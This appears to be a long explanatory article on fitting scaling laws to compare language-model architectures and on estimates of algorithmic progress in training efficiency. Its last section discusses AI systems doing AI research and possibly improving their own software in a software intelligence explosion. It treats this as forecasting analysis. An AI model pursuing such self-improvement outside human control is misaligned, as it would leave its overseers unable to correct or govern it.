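*Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for Delphi, a set of language models trained with one recipe. The runs used to fit the curves took up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the seven held-out runs took up to 333 times as much. On average, an ordinary loss surface missed the held-out losses by 0.149 and the Delphi team's forecast missed them by 0.018, so the fitting method can matter as much as the distance extrapolated.

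### Sizes, seeds and settings

Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from the losses of 485 published models. They concluded that five models are "a safe bet" for predicting a larger one. Several small models were often more useful than one large model, because a single unlucky run then had less influence. In the Pythia family, adding a model with 2.8 billion parameters could make the forecast worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not reveal the problem.

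They also tried to predict large models from a single smaller one, borrowing the dependence on model size from another family. For the OPT model with 175 billion parameters, the error grew with distance:

| Parameters of the smaller OPT model | Increase in size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 5.8 times | 15% |
| 13 billion | 13 times | 25% |
| 8.7 billion | 20 times | 37% |

The same method predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. Using several models in the fit, Choshen and colleagues also got reliable predictions for a Pythia model 34 times larger than those they fitted. These results don't suggest a universal safe distance for extrapolation, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling studies, found no consensus on one.

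Extrapolation also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters in the fitted runs. When Li and colleagues used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP. Using only runs with at least 22 led to a recommendation of more than 22. If an architecture's best ratio lies outside the tested range, both the recommended ratio and the fitted curve could therefore be misleading.

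**Seed noise** limits how accurately even a perfect formula can predict loss. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% between runs of the same architecture with different random seeds, and they consider an error of about 4% the best one can typically expect. That is a loose standard for comparing architectures, because lowering the loss by 4% at 10^20 FLOP takes about 2.2 times the compute on the frontier of Hoffmann and colleagues. The 3.5% is a maximum, though, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate the variation between seeds at 0.02, which is below 1% of a typical loss. But even 0.02 is more than half the loss gap between the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models.

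The finished Olmo models also followed different learning-rate schedules from the smaller runs used to fit the curves. The small prediction errors at 7 billion parameters suggest that this difference did little harm at that size.

Choshen and colleagues found that using losses from throughout training gave better forecasts than using only those from the end of each run, except when very early losses were included. For OPT and Pythia, the error could exceed 15% with losses from the first 10 billion tokens and fell to between 4 and 10% without them. Li and colleagues found that mid-training losses did not reliably help. These losses can also bias a comparison of architectures, because they understate the advantage of an architecture that gains more when the learning rate comes down late in training.

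The best learning rate also changes with model size. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it was 0.004 for transformers with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for those with 1 billion. Using the same rate at every size gave very different scaling laws from using the best rate for each. A close fit is not evidence of good tuning, because the fixed rate of 0.001 gave the lowest fitting error of all even though it was too low for the smallest models.

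The best learning rate can change with model size faster for one architecture than for another. The error from using a shared learning rate therefore won't cancel when architectures are compared, and it grows as the curves are extrapolated further.

### The refit of the Chinchilla data

Fitting software can also introduce an error after all the runs are finished. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues. They reconstructed 245 runs from a published plot, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss, to within about 0.01, from its colour. They left out five outliers trained on very little text for their size.

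Refitting raised the irreducible loss E from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366. For a model on Chinchilla's scale, the refit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, while the original surface implied about 70.

The cause was that the optimizer stopped too early. Optimizers typically stop when another step would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements fell below the threshold too soon. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

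Early stopping also explains the implausibly narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. In each bootstrap resample, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so all the resamples gave nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

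The next table compares the lowest loss at each budget according to the original constants, before rounding, and the refitted ones.

| Compute (FLOP) | Original constants | Refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.00 |
| 10^22 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 0.09 |

The two frontiers agree almost exactly at 10^20 FLOP, near the middle of the original experiments' compute range. At 10^24 FLOP, they differ by about twice the gap between the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. The refit predicts a loss of 1.96 at that budget, while the original constants predict the same loss with only about a fifth of the compute.

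Rounding caused a separate error. Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With all the constants rounded as they were in the paper, the predicted loss at 10^20 FLOP is 2.60 instead of 2.55. This gap is as large as many reported differences between architectures.

### Many curves can fit the same runs

Extrapolation can be uncertain even when the optimizer finds the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting method to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' highest and lowest predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

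These factors are large partly because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. On Hoffmann and colleagues' frontier at 10^23 FLOP, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by only about 0.1. But that change in loss is still about three times the gap between the Olmo models.

Some of the disagreement comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides the possible constants into regions and calculates the lowest fitting error each region could contain. It discards regions that can't improve on the best fit so far and splits the others into smaller ones. This guarantees a lower limit on the fitting error within the range searched. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180% above the minimum.

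Better optimization of the fit narrows the range of predictions, but the range may still be large. In an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum differed about 75-fold in the compute they predicted for the same loss. More training runs, especially at larger scales, would distinguish such curves better than further optimizing the fit to the same data.

The formula itself may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tests several formulas on 112 held-out runs with high compute. Near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues had an error of 3.47%, compared with 0.88% for a formula in which model size and data interact. A simple power law fitted separately at each ratio had an error of 0.77%. Comparing two architectures along a fixed ratio can therefore be more accurate than comparing full loss surfaces, as long as the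 ratio suits both.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Even an accurate forecast of loss may not show which model will be more useful, because loss averages over all tokens and two models with the same average can be good at different things. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li, 2026) compared the released Olmo transformer and hybrid on the same tokens after the same preceding text. The hybrid had lower loss on most types of words, with the largest gains on content words such as nouns and verbs. In artificial tests, it was better at tracking entities and remembering which pronoun to use. The transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket.

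Benchmark scores for the same pair also varied by subject. After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored 27.0 in mathematics and the transformer 23.3, but in code the hybrid scored 17.1 and the transformer 19.6. After mid-training, a further stage on selected data, the hybrid led slightly in code, 32.9 to 32.1. The hybrid's lower pretraining loss did not predict its early deficit in code, which may reflect the different pretraining mixtures as well as the architectures.

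*LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits curves that relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another, for both Llama transformers and Mamba models. Changing the pretraining data moved these curves more than any other change tested, including changing the architecture. This supports using loss to compare architectures trained on the same text, but the average loss over a dataset can still hide a specific weakness.

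The clearest evidence that architecture can matter comes from retrieval. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. A linear-attention model with added Canon layers, which mix information between nearby tokens, beat a Llama transformer on standard scores at every size. It also beat a Llama transformer that had Canon layers too. But the linear models were unreliable at retrieving facts even from a short context.

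Even with full attention, transformers struggled with harder retrieval. In one test, a model had to combine two statements to find a person's birth year, and random guessing would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. This test therefore separates the architectures less clearly than simple retrieval does.

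*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* found a similar pattern after fine-tuning. Pure Mamba models and models that mix sliding-window layers with full attention had competitive loss but were less competitive on other tasks. Hybrids of Mamba and attention consistently matched or beat the standard transformer. Loss was therefore not a reliable guide to other abilities, even for models with some full attention.

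Training loss can be misleading even when the architecture stays the same. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes second-stage training runs in which lower final loss came with worse downstream scores. The developers suspect the training data no longer resembled the tests. Measuring every model's loss on the same held-out text would help detect this, but would not replace tests of ability.

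Researchers can also fit a scaling curve to benchmark accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests models with hints of varying strength and fits accuracy as a joint function of compute and hint strength. Setting hint strength to zero then predicts larger models' accuracy on the ordinary benchmark. Researchers comparing architectures would still need to check these predictions on models outside the fit.

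### What a credible comparison reports

Published studies often omit information readers need to judge these errors. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described the training setup, 28 described the curve-fitting method, and 19 provided analysis code. Most papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

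Most of the surveyed papers also reported no meaningful check of the fitted law. The survey includes the architecture comparisons by Hestness and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol, Tay and colleagues, and Poli and colleagues. Of these, it records a check only for Hestness and colleagues.

A credible comparison reports at least the following:

- the parameters, tokens, compute and final loss of every run, and the rules for counting them;
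- five or more sizes per architecture, with several ratios of tokens to parameters;
- the learning-rate search for each architecture, the schedules of small and large runs, and the variation between seeds;
- the fitted formula with unrounded constants, the optimizer's starting points and stopping rule, and the range of predictions from other fits that are nearly as good;
- an interval for the difference between the architectures at each budget;
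- predictions for larger runs of both architectures, made before those runs, and the error in the predicted gap;
- separate scores for retrieval, code and other abilities that average loss can hide.

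## What can these comparisons say about algorithmic progress?

These comparisons suggest that much of the measured gain in training efficiency since 2012 came from running a few better methods at ever larger scale. The exact share is uncertain because the most important curves come from very small models.

In this literature, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, expressed as a compute multiplier between old and new methods. If the multiplier grows with compute, part of the apparent algorithmic progress depends on larger training budgets.

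### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this fall mainly from published results. They collected more than 400 language models with scores on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established sources of test text, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their formula is the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues with an added discount for time:

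L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. With N and D fixed, the parameter term shrinks at rate a and the data term at rate b as methods improve. One year of progress lowers the parameter term as much as multiplying N by e^(a/α) would, and the data term as much as multiplying D by e^(b/β). The product of these two factors is the yearly gain in compute efficiency.

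The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. By the same estimates, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over those years.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. The formula assumes that a year of progress saves the same share of compute at every scale, but they warn that some innovations may help only large models and others may stop helping as models grow.

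Their data could not settle whether the curves shift or become steeper. They also fitted versions with different exponents, including exponents that change over time, and these typically explained 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the preferred version.

### Selection and the choice of yardstick

The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to the text and understates progress. If good methods let developers succeed with less text, the fit overstates progress. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year,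 a correlation of 0.5 between skill and the amount of text produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Whitfill also gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Because progress compounds, a ninefold lower rate over the same years would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3.

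That correction is probably far too large. The 0.37 comes from a formula with an irreducible loss, but Ho and colleagues' preferred fit has none. Leaving it out lowers the exponent β, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues, but also lowers the time coefficient b, so the ratio b/β may hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that including an irreducible loss made no practical difference to their halving times. Selection could still bias the estimate in either direction, and Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass.

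A later estimate uses benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They then measured how capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, using three families of Llama models, each with one training recipe. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

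Using one family at a time gives values from 1 to 50, mostly because the slope for Llama 3.1 is much lower than for the other two. The 2025 paper also assumes that better methods never change the slope. It acknowledges that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but there was too little data to test this.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They replaced single components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older or alternative versions and measured how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving normalization from after each layer to before it reduced the compute most, by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor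 of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

These gains did not multiply. For the four changes that separate the older transformer from the modern one, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the total gain measured from the fitted curves was only 1.33. For all the changes since the LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The components of each design probably work best together, so reverting just one does more damage than its share of the total gain.

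Including estimates from other research for mixtures of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) raises the small-scale total to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, to see whether scale could close the gap.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
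|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. The 2.6 is roughly the product of the 1.33 for newer transformer components and the 2 for mixtures of experts. The table omits data and tokenizers because Gundlach and colleagues considered the estimates too uncertain.

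The second row comes from a calculation, not from training runs. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the older sizing rule. By their formula, correcting the balance between model size and training data reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The historical gain was this large only if developers followed the older rule, and for many models nobody outside the developer knows whether they did.

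The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but the 22,000 is for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360 over 2012 to 2023. An eight-month halving time over those 11 years would give about 93,000, which is 28 times their total.

The two studies also disagree on the largest item, the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated that it saved a factor of 6.6 in compute at 10^22 FLOP, with an interval from 3.2 to 28.2. Their method assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Because transformers became common in the same years as many other improvements, the general time trend may also include some of their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but that figure comes from an older comparison of translation models that Ho and colleagues cite.

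### How far the curves have to stretch

The 2023 budget is five orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM run, and the calculation seems to extrapolate the LSTM's curve even further. According to the published coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the older transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a ratio of about 1,400. But the transformer would need only about 230 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The first two rows of the table multiply to 1,300, close to the first ratio, so Gundlach and colleagues appear to have started from the transformer's budget. Starting from the LSTM's budget would make the total about 600 instead of 3,360.

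Small errors in slope matter as much. Even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 under the 25% changes in the exponent gap that Gundlach and colleagues tried. That is about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over 11 years.

In all these variants, the transformer and the better balance of parameters and tokens account for most of the gain. But a 25% change still leaves the transformer with a steeper curve than the LSTM. If better tuning gave the LSTM an equally steep curve, the transformer's advantage might stay near the 29-fold gap at the lower of the two measured losses, and the total would be only 200 to 300. Both the total and the finding that scale-dependent methods dominate therefore depend on the LSTM curve.

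Another limit is that the study tested only some of the methods in use. One critic pointed out online that recent models use dozens it didn't test, including newer optimizers and more compact forms of attention. A team member replied that they were trying to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. The study also leaves out gains from training models to reason at length, which became important later.

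### The same models, with and without progress

If multipliers depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixtures of experts, all made with the same recipe but each trained on more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

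The 63% comes entirely from the growth of training budgets, estimated at 4.1 times a year for notable models, because the LSTM does relatively worse at larger scales. A transformer with too many parameters and too little training text is a similarly misleading baseline. By the rebalancing formula, a correctly balanced transformer's efficiency relative to that baseline would grow by about 60% a year between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, again without any new idea.

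Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a similar thought experiment to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method. He imagines that the field switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. If the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, he argues, Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms for those years.

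A reader replied that the dataset contains many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets, so a good fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute. This is fair in principle, but date and compute rise together in the data, so the fit can't separate their effects well. When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, they got a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval so wide that it included no progress.

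A fast rate of progress relative to a 2012 baseline therefore doesn't mean that researchers are still improving on current models. The natural baseline for testing that is a recent transformer with a well-tuned training recipe.

### Data or model design?

An experiment from September 2026 used a baseline of this kind. The researchers took an open training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and searched for the best model size for each combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier selected useful pages.

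Loss isn't a fair way to rank text collections, because a model tends to be best at predicting the kind of text it trained on. The researchers therefore compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, better data has reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 since 2019, and better model recipes have reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined saving in compute was only about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times gives 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model.

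At first sight this experiment contradicts a reconstruction in which the transformer provides 72% of the gain. However, the two can both be right because they measure different things:

- Every recipe in the 2026 experiment is a transformer, so the change from the LSTM falls outside the comparison. The search for the best model size at each budget also removes the gain from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' rule. Its 3.7 has nothing to do with the 3.7 for rebalancing.
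- Gundlach and colleagues compared loss on one text collection. A test of that kind can't detect most of the benefit of better training text.
- The 2026 experiment measured gains at 10^19 FLOP. The reconstruction extrapolates to a budget about a thousand times larger.

Where the studies overlap, they agree that changes to the transformer's components since 2017 or 2019 have saved only a modest amount of compute at small scale.

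The 12.0 figure may not apply to large models. The researchers suspect that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, and that a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with everyday English questions. The collections might have ranked differently on a test of coding ability.

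Byrnes had guessed at a similar split in February 2026. He compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of benchmarks and cost $73 to train. He divided the 600-fold saving into factors of roughly 6 for lower hardware prices, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that uses the hardware better, and 8 for data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they are not a separate measurement.

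### Would a limit on compute slow algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If a method's advantage grows with scale, a developer who can't scale up doesn't get the larger gain. They estimate that progress since 2012 may amount to only about 20-fold for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

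The 88% share overstates how much of the past gain needed larger budgets, because methods that depend on scale also help at small scale. In logarithmic terms, a 20-fold gain is 37% of a 3,360-fold gain, so by these figures a little under two-thirds of the total came from moving to larger budgets.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put more weight on what remains possible with limited hardware. They divide innovations into those that help at every scale and those that mainly help with high compute. In small training runs at two scales, the first kind together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The second kind made the small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

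These two positions are compatible, because a limit can greatly slow progress without stopping it. The direct evidence from Sanderson and colleagues is also thin, because their experiments never reached a size at which the compute-dependent innovations helped. They also cite DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million GPU hours to train and did at least as well as a Llama model that took 30.8 million. But the two models differ in many ways, and DeepSeek-V3 is a large mixture of experts, a design that Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent.

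One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which would otherwise undermine the cap. In an August 2026 essay for Forethought, Tillman argues that if much of that fall depended on growing budgets, the cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

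Some proposals would hold algorithms back while letting training runs keep growing, in one case to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. This would be harder than people have assumed. Tillman expects it to fail because better methods have larger and more noticeable advantages at larger budgets. Even a poor implementation of the transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM at large scale.

Tillman's figures come from an earlier version of the reconstruction, which had a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM. Models today already have that gain, so under a compute limit introduced now, architecture changes alone would probably take longer than 13 months to double efficiency.

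Better data is the main reason to doubt that a cap on training runs would hold progress back for long. In Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence and accepted that scale probably explains part of the fast measured progress, but called the extrapolation from such small models heroic. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Ho found easier to explain by better data. A cap would not stop developers from filtering text or paying experts to write it. If filtering helps small models most, developers under a tight cap would also gain the most from it.

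### Can small experiments find large-scale gains?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as less useful. A method could even do worse in every small run and better in a large one. The reverse also happens. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

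The two largest items in the reconstruction differ in how much compute a researcher would have needed to find them. In Gundlach and colleagues' runs, the transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and a few runs of increasing size showed the gap widening. A researcher with very little compute could have found this advantage. The error in Kaplan and colleagues' sizing rule was much harder to see, because at 10^20 FLOP the rule raises the loss by about 0.03, barely more than the variation between random seeds. The increase grows to about 0.12 at 10^24 FLOP.

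Even experiments at several scales can therefore miss a change whose benefit is still within the noise at every scale the researchers can test. Tillman also points out that as a new method's advantage grows, showing that it beats a well-tuned baseline takes less care and judgement, so more compute partly substitutes for good research taste.

The gain from mixtures of experts may grow with compute, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a factor of 2 at every scale. Tillman cites later studies that estimate gains of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP, both rising with compute. These estimates disagree widely, but if the gain does rise, the scale-dependent share of progress is larger than 88%.

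### What follows for automated AI research

If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve their own software, which would make them better researchers and let them improve it faster, all on the same hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it could happen depends partly on how much past progress came from research effort and how much from larger training runs.

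Ho's essay for Epoch AI describes the usual model, in which doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, improvements come more and more slowly. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

Scale affects these estimates in two ways. Many of them assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, while Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Going from 3 to 10 by itself only about doubles r, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, though the essay says the increase would be several-fold. The estimates also credit research effort with gains that partly came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. If two-thirds of the logarithmic gain needed more compute, removing that part would more than cancel the increase.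 Ho thinks strong compute bottlenecks make an explosion less likely than he had believed, but he doesn't rule it out.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple version of the bottleneck. Let K be capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. The conventional model is K = A·T, so better algorithms help without limit even if compute stays fixed. The alternative is

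K = min(A, T)·T

Algorithms now help only while A is below T. With fixed compute, capability stops rising at T², no matter how much research the automated researchers do. This is an extreme case by design. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. That is too strong for a result that depends on LSTMs with at most 20.5 million parameters.

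Tillman thinks scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If new methods become available at each level of compute, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP. There might be many more useful methods at those scales than at 10^22. This weakens the case for a slow outcome but gives no positive evidence for a fast one.

Byrnes reaches a different conclusion from much the same evidence. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected sizing rule, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks this suggests that once people know what kind of system to build, they quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He expects some future type of AI to replace language models and to need little compute or training data.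 If developers reached near-best efficiency with it just as quickly, its capabilities could rise very suddenly. Byrnes acknowledges that the history of language models is weak evidence for this, and his conclusion depends on an architecture that nobody has built yet.
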